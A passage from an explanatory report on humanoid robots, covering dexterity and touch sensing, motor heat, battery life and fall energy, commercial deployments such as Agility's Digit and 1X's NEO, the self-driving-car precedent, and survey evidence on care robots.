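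Results since then are better but still narrow. The trained policy that turned a cylinder in the Galbot Team's simulated tests, for example, had learned only that kind of skill. Other researchers have focused on recording better demonstrations. The system in *HumDex* (2026) tracks an operator's fingers even when they are hidden from a camera. Operators using it succeeded in 91.7% of attempts at a set of humanoid tasks, compared with 74.6% for a system that tracked their hands with a headset. Policies trained on the HumDex recordings succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those trained on the headset recordings. The tasks included pressing down a door handle and putting a bread roll in a basket, which require a good grasp but little movement of an object within the hand.

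### Human and robot hands compared

A person can move the joints of one hand in about 21 independent ways. OpenAI's robot hand came close, with 24 joints including the wrist, but many humanoids have much simpler hands. The G1 that opened doors, for example, had seven joints per hand. Simple hands are easier to control and have fewer parts to break, and the Humanoid Olympics showed that two fingers can do a lot.

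The difference in touch is larger. Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. When DoorMan ran on the real robot, it had no touch sensors, only a camera and measurements of the robot's joints and motion.

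Robot hands also wear out, whereas a human hand heals from minor damage and lasts for decades. Brooks, who has sold robots to factories, writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of gripper with two parallel jaws, but only a few other types of hand.

The price of robot hands has become less of an obstacle for researchers. The parts for LEAP Hand, a 16-motor design that Carnegie Mellon researchers published in 2023, cost about $2,000. A factory would care more about the cost per hour of work, which could be higher for a cheap hand that needs frequent repairs than for an expensive one that lasts.

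### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025 Brooks argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous because their training data leaves out touch. Machine learning has succeeded in speech recognition, image recognition and language, and he thinks that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form, although people often describe these systems as learning everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks keep neighboring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. Language models divide text into tokens and learn which ones have similar uses.

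Engineers have long recorded and transmitted sound and pictures, but they have no standard way to record what a hand feels and play it back. Figure and Tesla were among the companies turning to videos of people at work. Brooks concludes that they were collecting the wrong data and that more of it would not help.

His evidence that touch matters comes largely from experiments on people. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles with several matches and takes about four times as long, though she can still see and can feel the forces in her muscles.

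The experiment shows that people use touch, but it is weaker evidence about robots. As one reader commented under the essay, the woman had learned the task with touch before losing it, whereas a robot can learn without touch from the start. A person who never had touch is a closer comparison. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. Her case suggests that vision can replace touch for many everyday tasks, but that people who rely on it work more slowly or can do fewer tasks.

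### Skill without touch sensors

Teleoperation, the basis of Tedrake's confidence in today's hardware, tests more directly what robots can do without touch. If operators succeed with little feedback from the robot's fingers, a policy could in principle do so too. The 91.7% success rate in *HumDex* gives this argument some support. But operators have a lifetime's knowledge of how objects feel. They can see that a bag is heavy and adjust before lifting it, while a robot trained only on video may never have learned how much force its motors need to lift a heavy object.

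Operators can also do worse than a policy when forces matter. In the DoorMan tests, expert operators with at least three months of full-time practice opened 80% of the doors, and beginners opened 60%. DoorMan was about 24% faster than the experts. Xue and colleagues saw that operators often misjudged the forces. This weakens Tedrake's test in one direction, because an operator's failure does not prove that the hardware is incapable. It also weakens Brooks's argument, since the policy beat the beginners and matched the experts without touch sensors. However, touch still played a part in the policy's training, because it learned from a teacher policy that received contact forces in simulation.

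Results on the Humanoid Olympics also count against the strongest reading of Brooks. His essay cites two of Holson's challenges, hanging up a dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, as examples of the dexterity that robots lack. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot washed off the peanut butter without force sensors, although it was slow and unreliable across the challenges overall. No one had yet claimed the shirt challenge. OpenAI's hand also turned the cube without touch sensors, though its best results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles.

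Robots may manage without touch partly by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared the problem to moving a chair with a car. At low speed, the driver can control where the chair goes through the car's position alone, and force hardly matters. But a robot moving at human speed hits an object hard if its position is slightly off. This could help explain why robots take several times as long as people to do household tasks. It also suggests that better cameras and larger datasets may raise success rates sooner than they raise speed.

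Robots can also sense force without artificial skin. In the springy motors that Kim pioneered, the electric current is roughly proportional to the force, so the motor works as a crude force sensor. Engineers have used force measurements for more than 40 years. To make a robot write on a whiteboard, for example, they program its arm to behave as if a soft spring pressed the pen against the board while a stiff one guided it along the surface. But someone has to choose the springs for each task. Agrawal's group is trying to make robots learn this kind of behavior in simulation.

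Brooks accepts that such signals help but thinks some sensing must be in the skin. He gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognizing objects by feel and pulling out the right one. A camera is no use there, and a robot cannot tell a key from a coin by the force on a motor.

Touch sensors are already on sale. GelSight, for instance, sells fingertip sensors in which a small camera films how a soft gel pad deforms. Researchers can also record touch during demonstrations. In a device from Agrawal's laboratory, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimeters away. The robot hand copies the person's fingers and records what its touch sensors measure, while the person feels the forces at the joints. Researchers still lack a large, shared dataset of touch data, which is hard to build because different sensors produce different signals and wear out with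 use.

The evidence supports a narrower version of Brooks's claim. Robots can learn many slow tasks in view of the camera without touch, which he had seemed to doubt. But Kuindersma, Hurst and Parada agree that workarounds will not give robots all-purpose dexterity, and Kuindersma thinks no useful autonomous humanoid could rely on position control alone. Brooks told a reader that he objects only to training from ordinary video, not to using other kinds of sensor. The best test would be to train the same policy on the same tasks with and without touch readings, including tasks that are fast or hidden from the camera, where touch should matter most.

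### Heat, batteries and wear

Even a perfect policy would have to stop when the motors overheat. An electric motor's force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its wires grows with the square of the current, so doubling the force produces about four times as much heat. Crouching is particularly demanding because the knee motors must push continuously even when the robot is still.

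Overheating has severely limited the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids. According to Understanding AI, Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. Unitree has since improved the design, and operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work followed by 10 minutes of rest. That raises the working time in an eight-hour shift from about 40–70 minutes to 2.7–4.8 hours.

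It is unclear how far this applies to other robots. Unitree uses cheap components, which may make the problem worse, and its robots are so popular with researchers that their faults are unusually well known. Other companies have occasionally mentioned overheating too.

Battery life is another limit. Tiangong Ultra used three batteries to win a half-marathon in April 2025, according to Business Standard's *China holds world's first robot half-marathon, most runners failed*. It finished in 2 hours and 40 minutes, an average of about 53 minutes per battery. Only 4 of the 21 robots finished within four hours.

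The simulated humanoid in *TACT-ful* used between 223 and 320 watts while carrying loads. At 250 watts, an eight-hour shift takes 2 kilowatt-hours. Storing that much energy would require about 8 kilograms of typical lithium-ion cells, while the whole G1 weighs 33 kilograms. A company can avoid the extra weight by swapping or recharging batteries during the day, so short battery life makes humanoids more expensive to use but doesn't rule them out.

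People walk more efficiently than humanoid robots because their tendons store energy at each step and release it at the next. Most humanoids have no equivalent and keep their balance by continually driving their motors. Better control can reduce some of this waste. In *TACT-ful*, a policy trained to yield to forces instead of resisting them used 8% to 14% less power than the comparison policy with the same loads.

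Wear is harder to predict, because some faults appear only after long use, like the loose cable that made Agility's robots fall when they crouched. A simulator can vary friction and weight widely, but it will not reveal a cable problem that nobody thought to model. Engineers have to run many robots for months or years to find such faults, however good the AI is.

### How hard a humanoid falls

Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking humanoid because legged robots can fall. The danger grows quickly with size, so videos of people standing next to small humanoids do not reassure him.

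His argument uses a basic scaling rule. If every length in a robot grows by a factor s, its volume and mass grow by s³. Brooks concludes that a robot twice as tall must put eight times as much energy into its movements. This is too low, because it counts only the mass. The energy that a falling body releases is

E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the distance its center of mass drops. Mass grows by s³ and the drop by s, so the energy grows by s⁴. A robot twice as tall would hit the ground with 16 times the energy. The same factor applies to a swinging leg at the same acceleration, because the force is eight times larger and acts over twice the distance.

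Real robots differ less in size than this example suggests. A G1 is about 1.3 meters tall, and if its center of mass drops by 0.6 meters, the fall releases about 200 joules. If it were scaled up to 1.7 meters with the same proportions, it would weigh about 75 kilograms and release nearly three times as much energy. A falling adult releases a similar amount, but the robot has hard metal parts, and its legs may still be thrashing as it tries to recover its balance.

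Stronger legs do not solve the problem. When a robot is scaled up by a factor of s, the strength of its legs grows with their cross-section, by s², while the weight they support grows by s³. Larger robots therefore need proportionally thicker legs, which add more mass. A designer can instead make the whole robot lighter and softer, as 1X has done with the humanoid it plans to put in homes. 1X still excludes families with young children from its tests, and other companies keep their humanoids away from people for now.

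### What better AI can and cannot fix

Better policies could ease several of these problems. They could make robots fall less often and more gently, avoid postures that heat the motors, and make better use of the force signals the motors already provide. AI might also speed up the engineering, although the coding agents in *RLE-Bench* were poor at designing a stable robot base.

Software cannot add sensors to a bare fingertip, store more energy in a battery or keep a legged robot standing once its motors have lost power. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed think force control and dexterity will not require breakthroughs such as artificial muscles. Most expect progress from a combination of better software, touch sensors and hands that are strong, light and springy. Such hardware seems achievable, but companies have to design, test and manufacture it, so it is unlikely to improve as quickly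 as language models.

Humanoids already beat people at some individual physical feats, but different machines hold the records. Tiangong Ultra's light frame and track-specific design help it sprint but would help little with carrying furniture. Unlike a person, it also cannot slow down after the finish line and walk away. A few feats involve more adaptation. *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026) describes a humanoid that played tennis against a person and adjusted to unexpected shots. Hurst told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that true progress would mean humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and producing real economic value.

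## What robots in commercial use show

Few humanoids do that kind of work yet. Companies shipped 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, puts the number installed that year at about 20,000. But he thinks only a few thousand humanoids are working and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

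### Robots that do paid work

Robots of other shapes have a longer commercial record. The table covers robots that work for a customer, or in their owner's factory or warehouse, without following a fixed script. The figures for Galbot come from Understanding AI, those for Digit from Nexithon Technologies, and the rest from Rivière and Denain. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources. They give the number of machines only for Digit, which has three at the site in the table.

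| Robot and task | Speed | Reliability | Human help | Who reports the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows warehouse items | Close to a person's | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | With rare items it cannot handle | Roboticists, in interviews (reliability) |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes | Apparently faster than a person's | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | An employee brings it to each container | Roboticists, in interviews (reliability) |
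| DYNA's robot folds towels for 10 commercial clients | About 60% of a person's, on napkins | 99% of towels accepted | None in a 24-hour napkin run | DYNA |
| Galbot's robot picks boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse | About 40 seconds an item | – | Training for each new product | A journalist who visited |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL insert connectors | Equal to a person's | 99% | – | CATL |
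| Loki's robot cleans offices and campuses | About a tenth of a person's, on taking out trash | – | Remote operators in many unusual cases | Loki |
| Agility's Digit moves totes (reusable bins) in a GXO warehouse | Not published | About 98% "while on-task" | Not published | Agility |

Most of the reliability figures are close to 99%, but a failure is far more serious in some jobs than in others. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, so about 2,000 failed the quality check, and someone could fold those again. If a robot fitted ten connectors in a battery pack and got each one wrong 1% of the time, nearly one pack in ten would have a fault unless a later check caught it.

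DYNA's total of 200,000 towels in three months probably came from more than one robot, unless its robots fold towels much faster than napkins. In DYNA's 24-hour run, a single robot folded about 35 napkins an hour. At that pace, 200,000 towels would take about 5,600 hours, and three months has only about 2,200.

A factory trial in China had a lower error rate. According to Nexithon Technologies, a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without a mistake and shortened one step in making a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. With no errors in that many tasks, we can be 95% confident that the error rate in those conditions was below about 0.13%. But the trial lasted only one shift, so it provides little evidence of the robot's durability.

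### Three humanoids in Georgia

Digit has the most public evidence of any humanoid, partly because its maker, Agility Robotics, went public in the US in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The logistics company GXO has used Digit since 2024 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, and confirms that the robots have moved more than 100,000 totes. Agility lists three robots at the site.

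Neither company says how many hours this took. If three robots worked 250 days a year for two years, each moved about 67 totes a day, or just over an hour's work at one tote a minute. The robots may be much faster than this while they are running, and idle or charging for the rest of the day. GXO gets far more work from other machines. At its warehouse for the fashion brand Guess in the Netherlands, 127 purpose-built robots help process 40,000 to 70,000 pieces a day, according to a GXO press release (2026). That is 315 to 550 pieces per robot, though the comparison with totes is loose because a piece can be a single shirt, and people and conveyors do part of the work. GXO also had more than 20,000 robots in service while its humanoids were still in pilots, according to FreightWaves' *GXO sees demand tailwinds across North America as automation drive intensifies*.

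Agility had only $1.8 million in sales in 2025. In *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, da Costa reports that about 64% came from related parties (investors and others with ties to the company). One investor's purchase of five robots made up more than half of the total. In the first half of 2026, Agility sold no robots and had $174,362 in revenue. But GXO has agreed to put Digits in two more warehouses from early 2027, and a repeat order from a large customer is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration.

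### Work that people still do remotely

Other well-known humanoids have even less of a commercial record. Figure has placed its Figure 02 robot at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a photograph in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) shows it beside safety fencing.

Tesla began making Optimus on a large production line in October 2026, but the first robots go to an internal program that collects training data. The company has not disclosed the price or the number built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk expects deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. He said that the hands, the AI and the robot's durability all need work first, and that the robot must not wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a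 problem*). Tesla has collected 500,000 hours of training data, nearly twice as much as the GEN-0 dataset. Yet simple new tasks may take days of training, according to a second-hand account in Mehr News' *تسلا در یک قدمی تولید هزار روبات انسان نما در هفته*.

1X is closer to selling a humanoid for homes. Its NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and customers reserved more than 10,000 in five days, according to 1X (2026). A reservation requires only a refundable $200 deposit, so the count shows interest rather than sales. The company plans its first US deliveries for the end of 2026.

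Early owners of 1X's NEO will get a robot that does basic chores by itself. For other tasks, they can book a 1X employee in the United States, who steers the robot using a virtual-reality headset, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The employee sees the home through NEO's cameras, though 1X promises to blur people and lets owners put rooms off limits. NEO won't clean those rooms either. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a human operator controlled every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even so, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. 1X's chief executive says NEO will handle most tasks autonomously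 by late 2026, though not very well at first.

Steering a robot through a whole chore takes an employee at least as long as it takes the robot, so the service moves the work to someone else instead of removing it. Teleoperation saves labor only if robots rarely need it. If each robot needs help 5% of the time, one operator could serve at most 20 robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same moment. A success rate that includes remote help is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much help the robots received.

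### Suitable jobs and the cost of setting them up

The robots in the table handle items that vary too much for a machine that follows a fixed script, but where they work and what they have to do hardly change. Understanding AI found the same pattern in nearly all humanoid deployments. It cites the roboticist Chris Paxton, who notes that many of these deployments fall into four groups: moving fairly rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes and folding clothes.

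Even a suitable job takes a lot of preparation. At Galbot's warehouse, training takes five minutes per item, so 5,000 products would take more than 400 hours. Most individual jobs large enough to justify that effort already have conventional automation. The remaining jobs are smaller or more varied, so a robot has to be easy to set up as well as skilled.

Preparing robots for new tasks may be getting faster. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, several roboticists were most impressed by a robot from the company Generalist that took a phone out of its box and put it back in. Generalist said it had prepared the demonstration in a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. In the past, a change in lighting could make such a demonstration fail. If robots can be prepared as easily for customers' sites, many smaller jobs could become worth automating.

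A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it, but Agility's planned charges for its next model, Digit 5, suggest a larger share. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports a price of about $200,000, a deployment fee of $20,000 and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years these add up to about $400,000, of which the robot is half and the deployment fee only 5%.

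But those are Agility's charges, and they may not include what a customer spends on rearranging a building or training staff. Agility may also pay for some of the preparation. Krishna reports in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public* that the company lost $2.7 million on its 2025 sales before research costs. It therefore spent about $2.50 to deliver each dollar of revenue.

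Customers can also rent a Digit 5 for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or about $107,000 a year over five years. That is about $15 an hour if the robot works 20 hours every day, and about $51 if it works one eight-hour shift on weekdays. If it moves half as many totes an hour as a person, it costs twice those amounts to do an hour of a person's work. Whether Digit pays for itself therefore depends on its speed and working hours, and Agility publishes neither for individual robots. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said that the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

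### Faults that appear only after long use

A loose cable in Agility's Digit robots shows why a good demonstration is weak evidence about a product. The fault appeared only in a few robots that had been at customers' sites for some time. When a fallen robot stood up again, its straightened leg pushed the cable back into place and the robot worked normally, so the cause was hard to find.

Long tests can catch random faults. If a robot fails on average once in 1,000 hours, a one-hour video has a 0.1% chance of including a failure and a 24-hour run has a 2.4% chance. Over the 65,000 hours that Agility reports for all its Digits, such a failure would happen about 65 times. Failures from wear are harder to catch because a new robot has almost no risk of them. A hundred new Digits could each walk for a few minutes without bending the circuit board enough to loosen the cable.

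Agility also learned from customers' sites what its design lacked. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, three years of use led the company to give Digit 5 stronger legs for repeated lifting and a battery that runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine. The previous model, Digit 4, runs for only two minutes per minute of charging, so it can work at most 16 hours a day, while the new battery would allow almost 22.

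Digit 4 also has to work behind barriers. Digit 5 should detect people nearby and then avoid them, stop or sit down. But each interruption reduces the time it spends working, and we won't know how often people come close enough to cause one until it works at customers' sites. Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s by November 2026, so these improvements have had little use so far.

### Why deployments can mislead in both directions

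Companies announce new customers more readily than returned robots. Even basic counts of robots in use can differ. The car-parts maker Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three Digits work in its US plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Agility's "nine customer facilities" could include sites where the robots have not started work, because Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* describes them as "deployment commitments". Figure, Apptronik and 1X are private and publish no accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether their sales are any better.

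Working robots can also make the technology look worse than it is. Companies need years to test and install a design, so today's deployments reflect decisions made well before the newest models existed. Digit 4 was already at customers' sites when the first VLAs were new. Galbot says its more recent installations are twice as fast as the one the journalist saw. In September 2026 Figure reported that, in its own test, its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had never seen, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behavior. No commercial deployment could yet reflect that result, or the experiments teams began to publish that same month in which Astra controlled robot arms directly.

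Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach working robots less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. Engineers need that time to find out how a method fails, and some methods never become reliable enough for a product.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have also taken longer than companies publicly said they would. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The same year, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

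In 2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, has robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles without a human supervisor by October, according to a company update reported in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That total had grown eightfold in three months, so a service can expand quickly once it works.

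The early cars could drive themselves most of the time, but the enormous number of rare situations slowed their deployment, as did legal opposition and the work of buying and maintaining a fleet. Proving that a car is safe is also slow. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident, from driving alone, that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles.

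The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that learning for manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. Household robots have an advantage over cars because most of their mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone. Testing is also quicker, since a small fleet could show within weeks that its robots fail at fewer than one task in 1,000. A confused robot can also usually stop and wait for help, which is dangerous in traffic. Companies could therefore sell household robots that are much less reliable than self-driving cars. Some chores are exceptions, such as cooking, which 1X will block its NEO robot from doing at first.

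In other ways, the robots have a harder job than self-driving cars. Homes and building sites vary far more than highways, as Scientific American points out. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch them in the right place with the right force. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be off by 10 centimeters when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

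Training data was also easier to collect for cars. People bought Teslas to drive, and the cars recorded data as they drove. Musk acknowledges that Optimus has no such fleet, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, so Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks at its own expense. A humanoid that cannot work by itself is of little use to a buyer unless someone steers it. One solution is 1X's remote sessions, a service that customers pay for and that also produces recordings from real homes.

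Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are common despite their limited skills, and Rivière and Denain estimate their combined market at about $10 billion. They suggest a different path from self-driving cars, which people tend to cite as a precedent because they disappointed. Owners of a robot vacuum or mower can tolerate a missed corner. The worst mistake a towel-folding machine is likely to make is a badly folded towel, so it resembles these household robots more than a robotaxi.

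## Why human roles might call for humanlike robots

Some robots do human work without looking human, such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, Amazon's Vulcan, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch. Companies that build humanoids still expect the human shape to matter, because they want a robot that can take over a person's job without any change to the workplace. Brooks calls this making robots "plug compatible" with humans. The easiest way to judge the value of a human shape is to suppose that robots of several shapes already have human-level skill, and ask what the human shape would add.

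### Buildings and tools

A robot shaped like a person could use existing doorways, stairs and tools, which would save the cost of rebuilding them. Rivière and Denain think this gives humanoids an advantage in homes. For getting around elsewhere, they expect shapes to vary with the terrain: wheels on flat floors, four legs on rough ground, and drones in the air.

Most indoor floors are flat, and many tall buildings have elevators. Aethon's wheeled T3 robots already travel between the floors of hospitals, and Loki's wheeled robot has taken an elevator to carry out the trash. Wheeled robots should be able to reach nearly everywhere in a building that suits wheelchair users. They also run for 10 to 20 hours on a charge, compared with two hours for the best four-legged robots, and are less likely to fall on someone. Loki's robot cannot close a trash bag because it has only one arm, so a second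 arm would help it more than legs would.

A company can also change the workplace to suit the machine. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with robots in its largest fulfillment center, which handles nearly half of its national online orders. Sometimes the product changes too. Brooks points out that soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, so suction is now the easiest and fastest way to pick up those packages. The argument from buildings and tools is therefore strongest where nobody can afford to rebuild, such as an old house with stairs.

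### One machine for many jobs

The head of Figure, quoted by Brooks, describes a choice between "millions of different types of robots" and a single humanoid that does millions of tasks. A factory could make one design in large numbers, which should lower its cost, and every copy could use the same software.

A general robot is most attractive when each task takes up little of the day. Suppose a small hotel has ten tasks, and each takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ten specialized machines would each stand idle for 90% of the shift. One general robot could do all the work, and it would be worth up to ten times the price of a specialized machine if it works as fast, costs no more to run and never has to do two tasks at once.

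A humanoid loses this advantage when it does one task all day. If it sorts parcels in one spot for a whole shift, it hardly needs its legs, but its owner still has to buy and maintain them. Shadow Robot's *Why Your Industry Needs Dexterity, Not Humanoids* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that 90% of humanoids will do simple, repetitive industrial and commercial work by 2050. If so, most humanoids would compete with specialized machines for the work best suited to those machines. Shadow Robot makes robot hands, so it has a commercial reason to argue against buying whole humanoids.

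General robots might also suit smaller firms that cannot justify a custom assembly line, although Rivière and Denain also describe a view that factories have little such manual work left. This is a good reason to want a general robot, but it doesn't necessarily need legs, since a wheeled base with two arms could also do many jobs and be made on a single production line.

### Learning from human bodies

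Video of people is plentiful. Goldberg doubts that researchers can recover precise hand motion from it, but a robot built like a person might make better use of the motion they can recover. Figure claims that its humanoids can learn directly from everyday human video because their viewpoint and joints resemble a person's. Roboticists call the obstacle for other robots the embodiment gap. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) defines it by the additional work a particular robot requires after it receives data or a model from a different body.

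For simple grasping, software can close much of this gap. *ART* (2026) used knowledge of how people grasp objects to guide a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The arm succeeded in 58.3% of 480 trials when it applied this knowledge directly, and in 86.5% when a network first adapted it to the gripper. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes one cause of failure. A person had marked parts of objects that a hand could wrap around, but some were too thick for the robot's gripper. A wider gripper could hold them, so a humanlike hand was not necessary.

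Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the loss on longer tasks. Their robots had grippers, and people wearing cameras recorded three to five hours of each task. Adding these recordings to the robot data raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and the accuracy of sorting eggs by color from 57% to 78%.

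They then compared the human recordings with a similar amount of data from the robot itself. The human data was nearly as good for sorting eggs and tidying a dresser, but for clearing a table the robot scored 25% with human data and 65% with its own. Recordings from a different model of robot arm also fell short on the table task. The team could not reliably estimate how far a person's hand was open in the human recordings, so the robot had to learn when to close its gripper from robot data alone.

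The best evidence for humanlike hands comes from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The team pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of video from cameras people wore as they worked, converting their finger movements into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independent joint movements. The robot then learned five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe, from at most 100 demonstrations each. Its average task score rose from 0.30 after pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000 hours. When the team pretrained the model on wrist movements alone, the robot did poorly and often held tools too weakly. The detailed finger motion was useful, and a simple gripper could not have reproduced all of it.

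Zheng and colleagues also fitted a formula for the model's error in predicting human movements:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

L is the error and D is the amount of human video. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, so the constants make sense only if D is in thousands of hours. On that reading, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, and the error would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours. The trend must level off before then, and the team does not extend it beyond the data.

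But a robot's hand may not need to match the human hand closely. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands that have only seven joints each. Human pretraining raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried, with 20 trials each. *EWAM* (2026) reports that pretraining on human data also helped a simulated two-armed robot at every stage of training the researchers checked, across 50 tasks. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question how much of the gain in *EgoScale* depends on a humanlike hand.

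How much a humanlike hand helps probably depends on the job. *CEI* (2026) found that transferring demonstrations between grippers and many-fingered hands became harder as tasks involved more contact, so a humanlike hand should help more with sorting cards than with moving boxes. It would not entirely remove the gap between people and robots, because they also move differently. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) concludes that this difference makes it necessary to use separate network components for people and robots. The 22-joint hand also needed about 50 hours of recordings from people and four hours of matched recordings from the robot before it could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones.

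None of these results supports giving robots legs. The robot with the 22-joint hands had a wheeled base, which the team locked in place, and a separate policy controlled the G1's legs. A direct test of the value of human shape would be to train the same policy on the same human video for two robots that differ only in their hands.

### What people want from a robot carer

In care, teaching, hospitality and reception, the worker's presence can be part of the service. People might find it easier to talk to a robot that has a face and uses gestures. But surveys about care suggest most people want robots mainly for practical help.

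*Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 telephone survey of 1,211 randomly selected Swiss adults. Respondents found robots that assist older people more acceptable than robots that listen and talk to them. The belief that robots would reduce the stress of caregiving explained the most variation in the answers, while fear of robots and of losing human care explained the least. The survey defined assistance as household chores, calls to family, and information such as the weather. A tablet can already do the last two, so support for robots in this survey is partly support for digital AI.

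Caregivers made a similar distinction. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people move around. They were most positive about logistics and heavy physical work, and less positive about tasks with a lot of personal interaction. They hoped for a lighter workload but worried about unreliable machines, lost jobs and too little human oversight.

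*Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) surveyed 235 adults, mostly around Lisbon. Respondents accepted robots' help with housework, shopping and medication much more readily than help with bathing, dressing or using the toilet. Generation Z reported more fear and discomfort than older generations. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence about Portugal as a whole, but *Investigating Elderly Individuals' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Companion Robots* cites earlier work that found the same division between chores and intimate care.

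Some evidence suggests that people like robots to look humanlike. The Portuguese respondents of every generation preferred this, although their emotional trust in robots was much lower than their belief that robots would be useful. But *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, found that familiar designs such as robotic pets were more acceptable than mechanical or abstract ones, so a robot can be good company without looking like a person.

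A robot's appearance also has to fit its role. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), 33 of 35 participants found a childlike robot friendly and easy to use. But when it asked adult questions, such as how satisfied they were with their lives, the mismatch made it seem "machine-like" or "inauthentic". Social appeal may not sell many robots anyway. In a Korean survey, *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks*, 33.7% of the reasons people gave for wanting a home robot were about saving time, compared with 8.4% about social features.

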